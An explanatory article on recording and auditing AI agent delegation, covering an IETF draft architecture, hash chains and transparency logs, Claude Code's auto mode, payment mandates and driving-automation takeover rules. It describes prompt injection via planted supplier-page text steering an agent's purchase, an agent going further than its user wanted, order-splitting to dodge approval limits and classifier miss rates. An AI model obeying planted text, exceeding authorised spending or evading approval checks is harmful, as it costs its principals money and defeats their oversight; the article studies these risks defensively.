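In the Internet-Draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose an auditing design for parties that share neither software nor an employer. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

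In this architecture, each party records its own part. Dana's software would record her request and any approvals she gave. A would record the authority it passed to C and D. The supplier would record C's order as it arrived, regardless of what C's log contained.

Every request carries a trace identifier, either in its headers or inside the access token. This code stays the same from Dana's first instruction to the last purchase. Each record also includes the identifier of the event that led to it. An auditor collects the records afterwards, groups them by trace identifier and puts them in order, so no central observer has to watch the work as it happens.

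For Dana's supplies, the auditor might end up with these records:

| Time | Kind of record | Made by | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Interaction 1 | Dana's software | Dana asks A to buy supplies | – |
| 10:00 | Authorization transition 1 | Dana's software | A's limit rises from nothing to €1,000 | Interaction 1 |
| 10:05 | Delegation 1 | A | C may order up to €600 | Interaction 1 |
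| 10:05 | Delegation 2 | A | D may order up to €600 | Interaction 1 |
| 10:20 | Action 1 | C's supplier | C orders goods for €580 | Delegation 1 |
| 10:25 | Action 2 | D's supplier | D orders goods for €500 | Delegation 2 |

The two actions add up to €1,080, so the auditor would find the €80 overspend that could not be seen from either agent's token, but only after the money had been spent. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the records for reconstructing events afterwards and leave live enforcement out of scope.

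Their draft is inconsistent about who makes the action records. In the overview, the agent makes them, but a later passage says they are made at the boundary where the action took effect, which for an order is the supplier. Having both would be useful, because if C's record and the supplier's differed on the item or the price, the auditor would know that something went wrong between the two.

### Permissions that change during the work

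The draft gives samples of all but the interaction record among its four types of record. In the action record, an agent creates a calendar event for a user at 10:00, with permission to write to the calendar until 11:00. In the delegation record, dated 10:01, the same agent lets a sub-agent send email until 10:30. In the authorization-transition record, dated 10:02, the user approves a change from read-only to read and write access to the calendar.

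All three samples have the same trace identifier. If they came from a real session, an auditor would notice that the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved writing. The auditor would also ask where the agent got the right to send email, which appears in only one of the records. These mismatches are probably accidental, since the samples are only meant to illustrate the format, but an audit could find problems like these only by comparing records.

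Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorization as a state that changes over time. Designers of older systems could decide in advance when permissions would change, but an agent's permissions may change during a task because it makes a decision, brings in a sub-agent or asks a person for more access. Their draft mentions a procurement agent that manages stock for days or weeks while policies and approvals change, so a list of its permissions from the first day could be wrong by the third.

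An authorization-transition record includes the old permissions, the new ones, the event that triggered the change and the party responsible. To work out what an agent was allowed to do at a given moment, an auditor starts with the first grant of permissions and applies every change up to that moment.

Suppose Dana withdraws all authority at noon on Wednesday. An order that C placed at 11:50 was authorised, and one at 12:10 was not. If the supplier's clock was fifteen minutes slow, its record would put the later order at 11:55. The supplier may also have accepted that order in good faith, because it checked C's token offline and the token had not expired. Good records can show when Dana withdrew her authority and when the supplier could have known about it, but not which of those times should determine who pays.

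### Why an agent's own log is not enough

If the supplier disputed C's order, the laboratory could produce C's log. The supplier would have little reason to accept it, since the laboratory runs C, stores the log and benefits if the log supports its case. A digital signature wouldn't help much, because the laboratory could have changed an entry before signing the log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself are useful for monitoring but can't provide non-repudiation to outsiders. Non-repudiation means that a party can't later deny what it did or recorded. They want a separate service to do the recording. Alternatively, they would let each agent keep its own records and send copies to the agents it deals with. This requires more trust in the operators, though an operator would find it harder to rewrite an entry once another company had a copy.

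A hash chain makes later editing visible. It relies on a hash function, *H*, for which nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same code. Suppose a log has three entries, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃. The recorder computes

*h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *r*₂)

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *r*₃)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. If *r*₂ is "C chose the item" and someone changes it to "Dana chose the item", *h*₂ changes, and so does *h*₃, because it depends on *h*₂. Anyone who has the original *h*₃ can therefore detect a change to any of the three entries.

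But the laboratory could change *r*₂, recompute *h*₂ and *h*₃, and hand over a log in which everything matches. The chain doesn't protect against tampering by the log's owner unless somebody else already has the original *h*₃.

An outside transparency log can keep the code. The log accepts new entries, never changes or removes old ones, and returns a signed receipt for each entry. If the laboratory registers *h*₃ on Tuesday and edits *r*₂ on Thursday, the recomputed code will not match Tuesday's receipt. The log needs only the code, so its operator doesn't have to see what C bought.

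The log's operator could still cheat by showing different histories to different people. To make this detectable, such logs usually combine their entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single code summarises the whole log. Observers can compare their codes to check that they were shown the same history. This structure also lets the operator prove that one entry is among a million with only about 20 codes, or 640 bytes if each code is 32 bytes long. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Where a single dishonest or hacked log would do serious damage, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several logs and checking that they agree.

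Registration has to be frequent, because the laboratory can still delete anything it recorded after the last receipt. The draft asks for consequential records to be registered before they leave the system where the agent runs, or as soon as a network connection allows. A receipt proves only that a record existed in a certain form at a certain time, so a false entry can get one as easily as a true entry.

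Under the draft, a record may have an attestation of the recording software, a log receipt, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence must be. If an attestation is missing, the recorder can note that, so an auditor doesn't mistake an unattested action for an attested one.

### A standard in its early stages

Most of the components needed to record who did what exist or are under development. The IETF has published standards for attestation and for delegated access, and its participants are drafting one for transparency logs. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind, an engineer at Ericsson, asked for an IETF session aimed at forming a working group to connect them. Kühlewind (2026) wrote in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each capture part of what happened. They lack a common way to link a user's intent,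 the delegations, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason. The request did list six areas of existing IETF work that it overlapped with, including OAuth, attestation, transparency logs and request signing by web bots.

The IETF went ahead with a "Birds of a Feather" session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* defines such a session as an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and listed short talks on uses by consumers, by companies that set up cloud services, and in records of speech and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible working group.

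Such a session can't set up a working group by itself, and the architecture is still an individual draft, due to expire on 11 March 2027. The draft lists six areas of further work needed, from record formats to the headers for the trace identifier, and the field names in its samples are placeholders. Companies can use it as a checklist of what to record, but they can't yet buy products that conform to it.

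### The Linux kernel's two lines

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, use a far simpler record. Anyone who submits a change must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line. A person must review the code, check that it meets the licensing rules, sign it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and the model version.

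One line records that an AI tool helped and the other identifies the person responsible for the result, so the kernel's developers don't have to classify a change as human, autonomous or hybrid. Neither line shows which parts of the code the model wrote, what the programmer asked for or how carefully the programmer read the result. A programmer could also use AI and leave out the line about the AI tool.

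The kernel's version-control system, Git, protects these lines with a hash chain. It computes each change's hash from the change's description, which includes both lines, and the hash of the previous change. Because many people have copies of the kernel's history, nobody could remove an "Assisted-by" line years later without being noticed.

The practice adds very little work because kernel changes already went through human review. Dana could sign for every purchase in the same way, but she would have to check each one, which is the work she wanted to delegate. If she signed only for the original instruction, the laboratory would need more detailed records of everything that followed.

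### Storage

Action records take up little space. The draft's sample record is about half a kilobyte, so an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would produce about 5 megabytes of records. The material the agent reads is much larger. If each action involved a 2-megabyte web page, full copies would come to 20 gigabytes a day.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that action records identify tool output by its hash, which is usually 32 bytes long. This saves space and keeps confidential material out of the record, but a hash can only confirm that a saved copy is genuine. If the supplier removed the planted text and nobody had saved the page, the investigator could not recover the text from the hash and would lose the best evidence of why C chose the wrong item. The laboratory could keep full copies of the pages that led to a purchase and only hashes of the rest. That would protect the laboratory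 in this case, but not if the misleading text had reached C through one of B's price searches.

### Joining records across companies

The trace identifier links the records only if every party passes it on. If a single service drops it, the auditor has to match records by time, amount and account. That might work for one €580 order, but not for a supplier that receives hundreds of similar orders an hour.

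Many services also don't use the OAuth tokens the architecture builds on. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains where at least one step relies on cookies, API keys (fixed codes that identify a program) or a company's own session tokens. A cookie may show that a request came from Dana's account but not which agent sent it. The supplier's record would then name Dana and the laboratory's would name C, and the auditor would need something else to connect the two records.

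Companies can already link requests within their own systems using Trace Context, another W3C standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz would build on it, but they note that it would need extensions for identity, delegation and authorization. They also require that when a task passes between organisations, each one's record be detailed enough for the other to interpret without access to the systems that produced it. The supplier would have to do this work, but Dana might get most of the benefit, so large buyers or payment companies may have to insist on it.

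### Privacy

An identifier that lets an auditor connect Dana's orders could let other parties connect them too. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that linked records could reveal what a person was trying to do as well as what they did. An observer learns little from a person's visits to several airline websites, but an instruction to an agent might reveal that the person has a medical condition, has a limited budget and is travelling to a job interview that their employer must not hear about. No single service needs all of this information, but services that share an identifier might piece it together.

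Flanagan also separates authority from identity. A service can confirm that an agent may do something without learning who gave it permission. Dana's supplier needs to know that somebody will pay for the order, but it doesn't need her name or the purpose of the experiment. A list of reagents with a stated purpose could reveal unpublished research.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge much of this. They warn in their draft that the trace identifier, the list of earlier agents and the links between records could show an outside company roughly how large a task was, who took part and how they divided it. Companies already use similar data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts. Even a transparency-log entry containing only a hash reveals that something happened at a particular time.

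The draft offers several remedies. An agent could use a different pseudonym with each service, so two suppliers could not tell they were dealing with the same laboratory. The laboratory could replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems, and keep the key. It could also encrypt the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor could read it.

Pseudonyms give the laboratory more control over the evidence. To trace C's order, the supplier would have to ask the laboratory who was behind the code, and the laboratory might refuse or claim to have lost the key. Encrypting the identity so that an independent auditor can decrypt it avoids this problem, provided both sides agree on the auditor before anything goes wrong.

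Selective disclosure would let the laboratory reveal part of a record and prove it genuine. The recorder hashes each field separately and registers the hashes. In a dispute, the laboratory could show the supplier the amount and time of the order but withhold its purpose. The recorder must add a random number to each field before hashing it. Otherwise, the supplier could discover a withheld amount by hashing every amount from €1 to €1,000 and seeing which result matched.

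The laboratory could also delete records after a set period. An append-only log can't remove its entries, but if it contains only hashes, the laboratory can delete the underlying records, and the remaining hashes reveal very little. Choosing the period is difficult because Dana might discover the wrong goods within days, while a tax inspector or a court may want the records years later. The draft leaves rules on redaction and retention to a future document.

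### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

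These duties are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively.

The Act details what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not explicitly require a record of who approved an action or which agent delegated it. An agent that buys laboratory supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk, so in Dana's case, whether such records are kept would depend on the laboratory, its suppliers and their contracts.

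## How could an agent's classification change while it runs?

Records of this kind can hold five facts about each action: who set the goal, who chose the action, who approved it and how, whose credentials the agent used, and who could have stopped it. Anyone who needs a label for Dana's agents can work it out from those facts, so nobody at the laboratory has to pick one label and defend it all week.

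No existing standard contains this list. It is a synthesis of schemes that each cover one or two of the facts. Directive 3000.09 turns on who selects the target, the levels of Feng and colleagues on the user's role, and access tokens on whose authority lies behind a request. For C's wrong order, the entries would look like this:

| Fact | C's order for €580 |
|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Dana, through A's instruction to C |
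| Who chose the action | C, after reading the planted text |
| Who approved it, and how | No person; the order fell within the €600 limit that A had set |
| Whose credentials the agent used | The laboratory's, through C's token |
| Who could have stopped it | A, if it had checked the order first; Dana had the power but did not know |

The approval entry has to include how the action was approved, because a click on this particular order, a standing rule and another program's check are very different kinds of approval. The last entry should name a person only if they both knew about the action in time to stop it and had a way to do so.

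Sub-agents make it easy to misattribute the goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives its parent agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the whole task looks as if the user had authorised it. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. Dana's records would similarly have to separate what she asked for from what A added.

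### Calculating a label

Suppose in a later week Dana lets A spend €2,000 and place all the orders itself. On Monday, orders over €300 need her approval. On Tuesday, she switches to automatic approval. On Wednesday, A picks a supplier the laboratory has never used, which switches A back to asking for approval, this time for every order.

One possible rule classifies an agent by the share of its orders in a given period that a person decided. An order counts as decided by a person if someone chose it or approved that specific order beforehand. The agent is "human-controlled" if the share is at least 90%, "autonomous" if it is at most 10%, and "hybrid" otherwise.

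| Period | Orders | Approved by Dana | Share by number | Share by value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €40, €60, €90, €110, €450 | €450 | 20% | 60% | Hybrid |
| Tuesday | €350, €120, €80 | None | 0% | 0% | Autonomous |
| Wednesday | €400, €100 | Both | 100% | 100% | Human-controlled |
| All three days | Ten orders, €1,800 | Three orders, €950 | 30% | 53% | Hybrid |

The same agent gets all three labels in three days, and calling it "hybrid" for the whole period doesn't accurately describe Tuesday or Wednesday. The right period to classify depends on what the label is for. In a dispute over Tuesday's €350 order, only that order matters, while an insurer setting a premium might look at a year. The parties should agree on the period beforehand, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can often pick one that gives the label they want.

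The label depends on the rule as much as on the period. If only orders that a person chose counted as human-decided, every row would be labelled "autonomous", because A chose all ten. If the laboratory counts by number, raising the upper limit for "autonomous" from 10% to 25% would change Monday's label even though the same things happened. Engin and Hand give a medical parallel in which changes to the diagnostic thresholds for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly influenced how many people received the diagnosis. A laboratory can recalculate old weeks under a new rule if it has kept the five facts, but not if it has kept only the labels.

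### States and triggers

A calculated label describes the past. To control what A may do next, the ordering software needs a current state, meaning the set of rules now in force. Each possible change of state needs a trigger and a party entitled to make it. The software also has to log the change, much like the authorization-transition record that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, with the time and the old and new rules. Dana's arrangement could have four states:

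| From | To | Trigger | Who may make the change | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask above €300 | Automatic | Dana's request | Dana | When the permission expires |
| Automatic | Ask every time | A supplier new to the laboratory | The ordering software | The supplier and the waiting order |
| Ask every time | Ask above €300, or automatic | Dana has checked the supplier | Dana | What she checked |
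| Any state | Stopped | Budget spent, or a request to stop | Dana, the finance office or the software | The reason and any unfinished orders |
| Stopped | Ask every time | Somebody has fixed the problem | Dana | What changed |

The unfamiliar supplier triggers "ask every time" because under Monday's rule a €200 order to that supplier would still go through unseen.

Other triggers could come from the task. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the right amount of oversight depends on the work. They suggest using fixed checks when conditions are stable and bringing in a person as needed when they are uncertain. They would also set stricter limits on irreversible actions. Dana might let A buy gloves automatically but have it ask before buying a custom-made reagent that the supplier won't take back.

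People already use such triggers informally. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own coding. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out.

A change of state also has to apply to the sub-agents, or A could avoid Dana's approval by passing the order to C. In Claude Code, sub-agents running under auto mode go through the same checks as the main session, and the software ignores any looser setting in a sub-agent's configuration. An administrator can also withdraw auto mode from sessions already running.

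### Tightening and loosening

Software can safely tighten the rules by itself in most cases, because a mistake usually causes only a delay, such as when Dana has to approve an order that didn't need approval. Loosening them by mistake could let A spend money that nobody authorised. The attenuation rule for delegation chains is based on the same reasoning.

Letting A loosen its own rules would also be a security risk, because a supplier's page could contain text instructing it to do so. Anthropic's documentation describes several defences against this in Claude Code. If a user says to wait for a review before deploying, auto mode blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. Auto mode also blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to its own interface. A project's settings file can't start a session with all checks off, so downloading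 someone else's project can't remove them.

The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a restriction stated only there may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

Loosening the controls on A requires authority, but Dana doesn't have to approve each change as it happens. She could agree in advance that A returns to the €300 rule once it has met certain conditions.

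Those conditions should be harder to meet than the ones for staying in the looser state. Suppose the software tightens when Dana has had to correct three of the last 20 orders, and loosens as soon as the number falls below three. If the daily count runs 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, A changes state four times. If the software loosens only when the count reaches zero, A changes state twice, on the second day and the last. Control engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Thermostats use it to keep the heating from turning on and off every minute.

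However, automatic tightening lets anyone who can set off a trigger delay the laboratory's work. Frequent approval requests may also make people less careful, as the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests.

### Claude Code's fallback

Claude Code tightens control automatically in this way when it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change either limit. The session total resets only when it reaches twenty and triggers the return to manual approval.

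If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. A person has therefore authorised the agent's return to greater autonomy, but the same click both permits one command and turns auto mode back on. Asking the user about each separately would be safer and would leave a clearer record of what they meant to allow.

Some Claude Code sessions run from a script, with nobody to ask. An earlier design ended such a session when it reached a limit. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

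When the fallback happens depends on how often the classifier makes mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before getting twenty mistaken blocks, if the mistakes were evenly spread. They are probably clustered, since Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. In those cases the user is the right person to ask, but the fallback is weak evidence that the agent has misbehaved.

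Dangerous actions that the classifier misses never add to the count. The same evaluation included 52 real cases where an agent went further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

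Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

These experiments tested the trigger for switching to a person, but not whether users make good decisions after the switch, so they don't show how much safety it adds.

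### Payments with and without the person

Payment systems can classify each purchase separately. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, distinguishes purchases made while the person is present from those made while the person is absent. If Dana is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she will be absent, she signs her conditions in advance, such as a product and a price limit, and the agent buys when an offer meets them. Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the person was present.

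Under this scheme, Monday's €450 order is a person-present purchase and Tuesday's €350 order is a person-absent one. Each label covers a single event, so neither can go out of date. But "present" shows only that Dana signed for the basket. C's wrong order would also have counted as person-present if she had approved it on the day.

### Takeover requests in cars

Automated cars have the most detailed rules for changing who is in control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. While active, the system drives the car.

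The system is off whenever the driver starts the car. The driver must deliberately activate it, and it will turn on only if the driver is belted in and available, the system has passed its self-check, the data recorder is working, and the road and weather are suitable. If any of these conditions stops holding, the system normally has to immediately ask the driver to take over. Giving the system control therefore requires the driver's decision and all of the conditions, but the failure of any one condition is normally enough to start returning control to the driver.

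The system keeps driving during a takeover request. It must make the warning more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a manoeuvre to stop the car, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began unless a severe failure requires it. After such a stop, the driver must restart the car before turning the system on again. Claude Code is much less strict, since it returns to auto mode after one approval.

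The recorder stores each activation, deactivation and takeover request, with its cause, the time to within a second and the software version. A deactivation entry distinguishes a driver who pressed the off button from one who turned the wheel, braked or accelerated. Investigators can therefore find out who was driving at a given moment and why. Dana could copy the rule about the recorder, so that A should leave the automatic state if the laboratory's log stops working.

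Rules for more capable vehicles are newer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists late amendments to the requirements on fallback and data recording.

### The thirty seconds before a crash

A record of the exact moment of impact could mislead if the automation had switched off just before. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, addresses this in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. The companies named in the order must report certain crashes if driver assistance at SAE level 2, or a higher level of automation, was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to engage the system in that period counts even if the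 car rejected it.

For level 2 systems, the duty covers crashes in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the order in its current form and said it was planning to make it a permanent regulation.

The test determines which crashes companies report, not who caused them. A driver who took over 25 seconds before impact may have had plenty of time to avoid the crash. But the look-back period means the automation's part is still recorded, and purchases need a similar rule. If A spends an hour choosing a supplier and asks Dana for approval ten seconds before the offer expires, her approval shouldn't make the whole purchase count as a human decision.

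### Mistaking the current mode

People can misjudge which mode a system is in, especially if the mode changes by itself. In July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed. It had stopped doing so when it changed modes after actions by the pilot at the controls. The plane became too slow and hit a sea wall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

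UN Regulation 157 is meant to prevent such confusion. The car has to show clearly when the automated system is active and signal when it turns off. The car may not then switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might think the automated system was still driving.

Claude Code displays its mode in a status bar, but a user can still change the mode by accident. In a terminal, pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next mode. Users who have enabled the mode that skips nearly all checks pass through it on the way to auto mode. When Claude is planning, Shift+Tab leaves planning mode, but if Claude has just presented a plan for approval, pressing it approves the plan.

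Mode names can also mislead an investigator. The mode that asks before most actions is called "Manual" on the screen but "default" in the settings, even though most new sessions now start in auto mode. Someone who reads "default" in a log could easily conclude that the agent was in auto mode when it was in the mode that asks before most actions. A transition record should therefore state what the agent could do without asking, as well as the mode's name.

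### Handing over too late

At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and a driver who has been reading has to understand the traffic in that time. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires the automated driving system to monitor whether the driver is available. The system checks for at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, conscious head movements or use of the controls. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

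Handover is easier for most software agents because they can wait. Dana's order can safely sit in a queue for an hour. But waiting can cause problems when an offer is about to expire or an agent works overnight, as some of Nuro's research agents do. The engineer at Nuro often has three or four sessions running at once, and a problem that affected them all could lead to several requests at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues note that designers need to work out how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

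Handing control to a person is therefore not always safer. If the person is absent or has no time to understand the problem, the system needs a safe state it can reach alone. For a car this means stopping, preferably out of traffic. A could leave the order unplaced and release any money reserved for it, though that would be the wrong choice if an experiment depended on the delivery.

### Arranging the label

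When duties depend on a label, companies have a reason to influence it. Suppose a rule required extra insurance for any agent that was not "human-controlled". The laboratory could have A ask Dana to approve 90 harmless price searches. Since she also approved three of the ten orders, she would have approved 93 of 100 actions, enough for the label. A rule that counted only purchases, or weighted actions by their consequences, would prevent this.

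The €300 threshold has a similar weakness. A could split a €580 order into two orders of €290, neither of which would need approval. It might do so without intending to deceive, because smaller orders went through faster. The software should add up related orders before it applies the limit.

Companies' self-reported labels also need checking. NHTSA found that companies had reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa, and is working with them to correct the data. The errors may have been innocent, but they went into the figures the public uses to compare the two kinds of system.

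### A few stable categories

Constant recalculation would make these problems worse. Nobody could learn the modes, and companies would be unsure of their duties, as Engin and Hand warn.

An agent's classification can change while it runs, even if the definition of the category stays the same. In Great Britain, a vehicle counts as driving itself if it is in a mode in which no individual controls it or needs to monitor it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A car can therefore meet the definition on the motorway and stop meeting it at the exit.

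The same approach would suit software agents. A regulator could define a few states, each with fixed duties, and require operators to record every change between them. Dana would need to remember only whether A asks before every purchase, asks only above €300, buys automatically or has stopped. The five facts for each action would still hold the detail. An auditor could use them to find that Dana approved Wednesday's €400 order but did not choose it.

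Four states will be too many for some users and too few for some agents. Claude Code has six permission modes, and users can add their own rules to most of them, so two sessions in the same mode may allow quite different actions. An operator should therefore also save the rules in force whenever the state or the rules change.

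## Can the records be trusted?

A valid signature proves only that somebody used a particular private key. Anyone investigating the wrong order still has to infer who held each key, whether the holder made the decision, whether events happened as recorded, and which step caused the failure. Any of these inferences can be wrong even when the earlier ones are right.

### From the key to its holder

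Suppose a log shows that Dana's key was used to approve an order at 10:20. Dana may have approved it herself, but a colleague may have used her unlocked computer, a thief may have copied the key, or she may have lent it to an agent. A person's action can also be recorded as an agent's. If a technician copies agent C's token and places an order, the supplier will record the order as C's, much as people could post as agents on Moltbook.

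South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to everything a doctor could see, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat about unused information. The credentials are genuine, but the portal can't detect that its user is unable to process video. An access log based on that login would list the doctor as the person who opened the records.

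One remedy is to give every agent its own key, so that agents never sign with a shared, long-lived one. Kühlewind and Birkholz would have the agent's software generate and keep the key, with a short-lived credential tied to it. The credential could also mark its holder as an AI agent, so that a service doesn't mistake the agent for a program under a person's direct control.

This makes lending and copying harder, but anyone who controls C's computer may still be able to make C's software sign something. Dalugoda leaves theft of the issuer's key out of the HDP protocol's threat model and treats it as an operational security issue. That is reasonable for a protocol designer, but an investigator still has to consider theft. Evidence of theft will usually come from outside the delegation record, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a report made soon after a key went missing.

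### What attestation adds

Attestation connects a record to the software that made it. Typically, a security chip stores hashes of the software as the computer starts. A checking service sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the hashes and the number with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old signed response. The service then compares the hashes with those of approved software and issues a signed result.

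If C's record includes such a result, Dana has good evidence that approved software in a known configuration produced the record. But the auditing draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz uses "attestation" for anything from an agent's signed claim about itself to hardware evidence that an outside service has checked. An auditor therefore needs to know which type of attestation a record contains.

A check of the agent's software may not cover the model. Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs in data centres, can show which machine or container (a packaged program) is running, but not which model weights are in use or whether the agent is behaving as expected. An identity document can include a hash of the model, but this doesn't prove that the agent used that model for a particular order. C's software might also send its prompts to a model on another company's servers,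 and an attestation of the laboratory's computer would reveal nothing about those servers.

Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with its declared profile to detect a swapped model. Their scheme doesn't need special hardware, which makes it easier to adopt. But it could miss a single wrong order at a plausible price, which would hardly change the statistics of an agent that places hundreds of orders.

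In Dana's case, nobody swapped the model or altered C's software. C only read the planted text, so attestation would have given the same result before and after C opened the page.

### Proof of a person

*Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person and doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without disclosing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on others. One person therefore can't use an issuer's credentials to open many accounts on a site, and two sites can't use the pseudonyms to link someone's accounts.

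The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which launched in 2023 and scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. HDP allows an optional check that the person who authorised the task has a proof-of-humanity credential. South and colleagues propose combining personhood credentials with delegation, so that an online space meant for people could admit an agent acting for a verified person. They note that the age checks used for Australia's social media ban, such as face scans, might otherwise shut out agents that people use legitimately.

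A personhood credential shows that a real person obtained it, but that person may since have lent, sold or lost it, a problem that Adler and colleagues acknowledge. A service can reduce the risk by asking for a new biometric check, which is evidence that the right person is present at that moment. The person could still pass the check and then let an agent do everything else.

These credentials would be of limited use to Dana's supplier, which mainly wants to know whether the laboratory will pay. They are more useful against fake accounts, where only the number of people matters, not their names. They can't prove that no person was involved, which is what Moltbook's readers wanted to know.

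### From the holder to the decision

Even if C held its own key and sent the order, that doesn't mean anyone in the delegation chain wanted that item. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at a commercial computing service. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory contained the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, then let it overwrite the billing records.

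The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own authority to carry out the user's request. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

C was in much the same position. Whoever wrote the planted text couldn't spend the laboratory's money, but C could, and the text steered how C spent it. Every token was valid, and the signatures would have looked the same on a correct order.

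Hardy proposed fixing this with capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for a particular file. Users can't pass on a capability they don't have, so nobody could have directed the compiler to the billing file this way.

This helps an agent only if its principal can be specific. Dana could let C order three catalogue numbers instead of "supplies", and the planted text could then influence only the choice among those three. But she may be using an agent because she doesn't know which product she needs. In that case C's choice has to depend on what it reads, so whoever writes the supplier's page can influence that choice. The compiler received its file names separately from the code it translated, but a language model reads its instructions and the supplier's page as one stream of text,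 and it can mistake part of the page for an instruction.

### Confirmation on a separate device

Dana could take back the final decision by confirming each order on a device the agent doesn't control. C would propose a purchase, and the payment service would send the supplier, item and price to her phone. If she approved, the phone would sign those exact details. Neither C nor an intruder on her computer could approve the order for her. EU rules already require something similar for most online payments, where the approval code must be specific to the amount and the payee.

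The phone needs to show text taken from the order itself. If it showed a summary written by C, the planted text might lead C to describe the wrong item as "reagents for Tuesday". Dana would then approve one thing while the supplier received an order for another, and the log would contain her genuine signature.

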